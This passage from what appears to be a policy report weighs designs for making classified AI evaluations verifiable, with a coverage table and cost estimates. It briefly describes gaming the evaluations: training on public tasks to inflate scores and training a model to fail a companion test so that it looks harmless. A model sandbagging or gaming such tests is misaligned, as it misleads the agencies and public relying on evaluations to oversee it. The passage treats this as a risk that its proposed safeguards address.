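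The agency has to recheck the link between companion and classified scores as models change. The best models may all reach 100% on the companion test while still differing on the classified one, or a new model may have a skill that only one of the tests requires. Developers could also train their models on the public tasks, which would raise companion scores without necessarily raising classified ones. This gap can be large when a developer creates it deliberately, as with the 99% and 30% scores in the audit attack. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could instead train it to fail the companion test.

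Outsiders would see only the companion score, so they wouldn't notice that it no longer tracked the classified score. The agency could run both tests on every new model and announce when the difference exceeded the expected margin, without revealing the classified score. It could also keep each year's companion tasks unpublished until it had tested that year's models, then publish them and write new ones.

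### Combining the designs

The table shows how far each design would help outsiders apply the five tests. "Yes" assumes that the evaluator carries out the design well and that the material can eventually be made public.

| Design | Repetition | Correction | Comparison | Extension | Lasting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured report | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Private computation | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
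| Commitment | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Paired reports | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Delayed release | Yes, late | Yes, late | Partly | Yes, late | Yes |
| Scored forecasts | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Companion test | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Delayed release covers the most by itself, but outsiders must wait for it. Combining it with a structured report, a commitment and a companion test would cover all five. Outsiders would get the method and the margin of error immediately, could compare models on the companion test, and could later confirm that the released tasks were the ones the laboratory had used. The agency would still need cleared assessors for tasks it can never release.

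Most of the cost would be for writing tasks. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their reporting criteria can be met in a few sentences, and computing a hash costs almost nothing. CAISI's agreement for chemical and biological benchmarks was worth up to $3 million. If a companion test cost $3 million to build, and replacing a fifth of the tasks in either test cost $600,000, the agency would spend $3.6 million on tasks in the first year and $1.2 million in each later year. Five people to review releases and keep records might add $1.25 million a year, at an assumed $250,000 each. The total would be roughly $5 million in the first year and $2.5 million in each later year, before computing costs.

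That would be a quarter of CAISI's regular $10 million budget every year, but very little for the Pentagon, where Military Times reports cuts of $300 million to the weapons-testing office alone. The estimate also assumes that officials would agree to declassify the retired tasks, and an evaluator can't secure that agreement by spending more.
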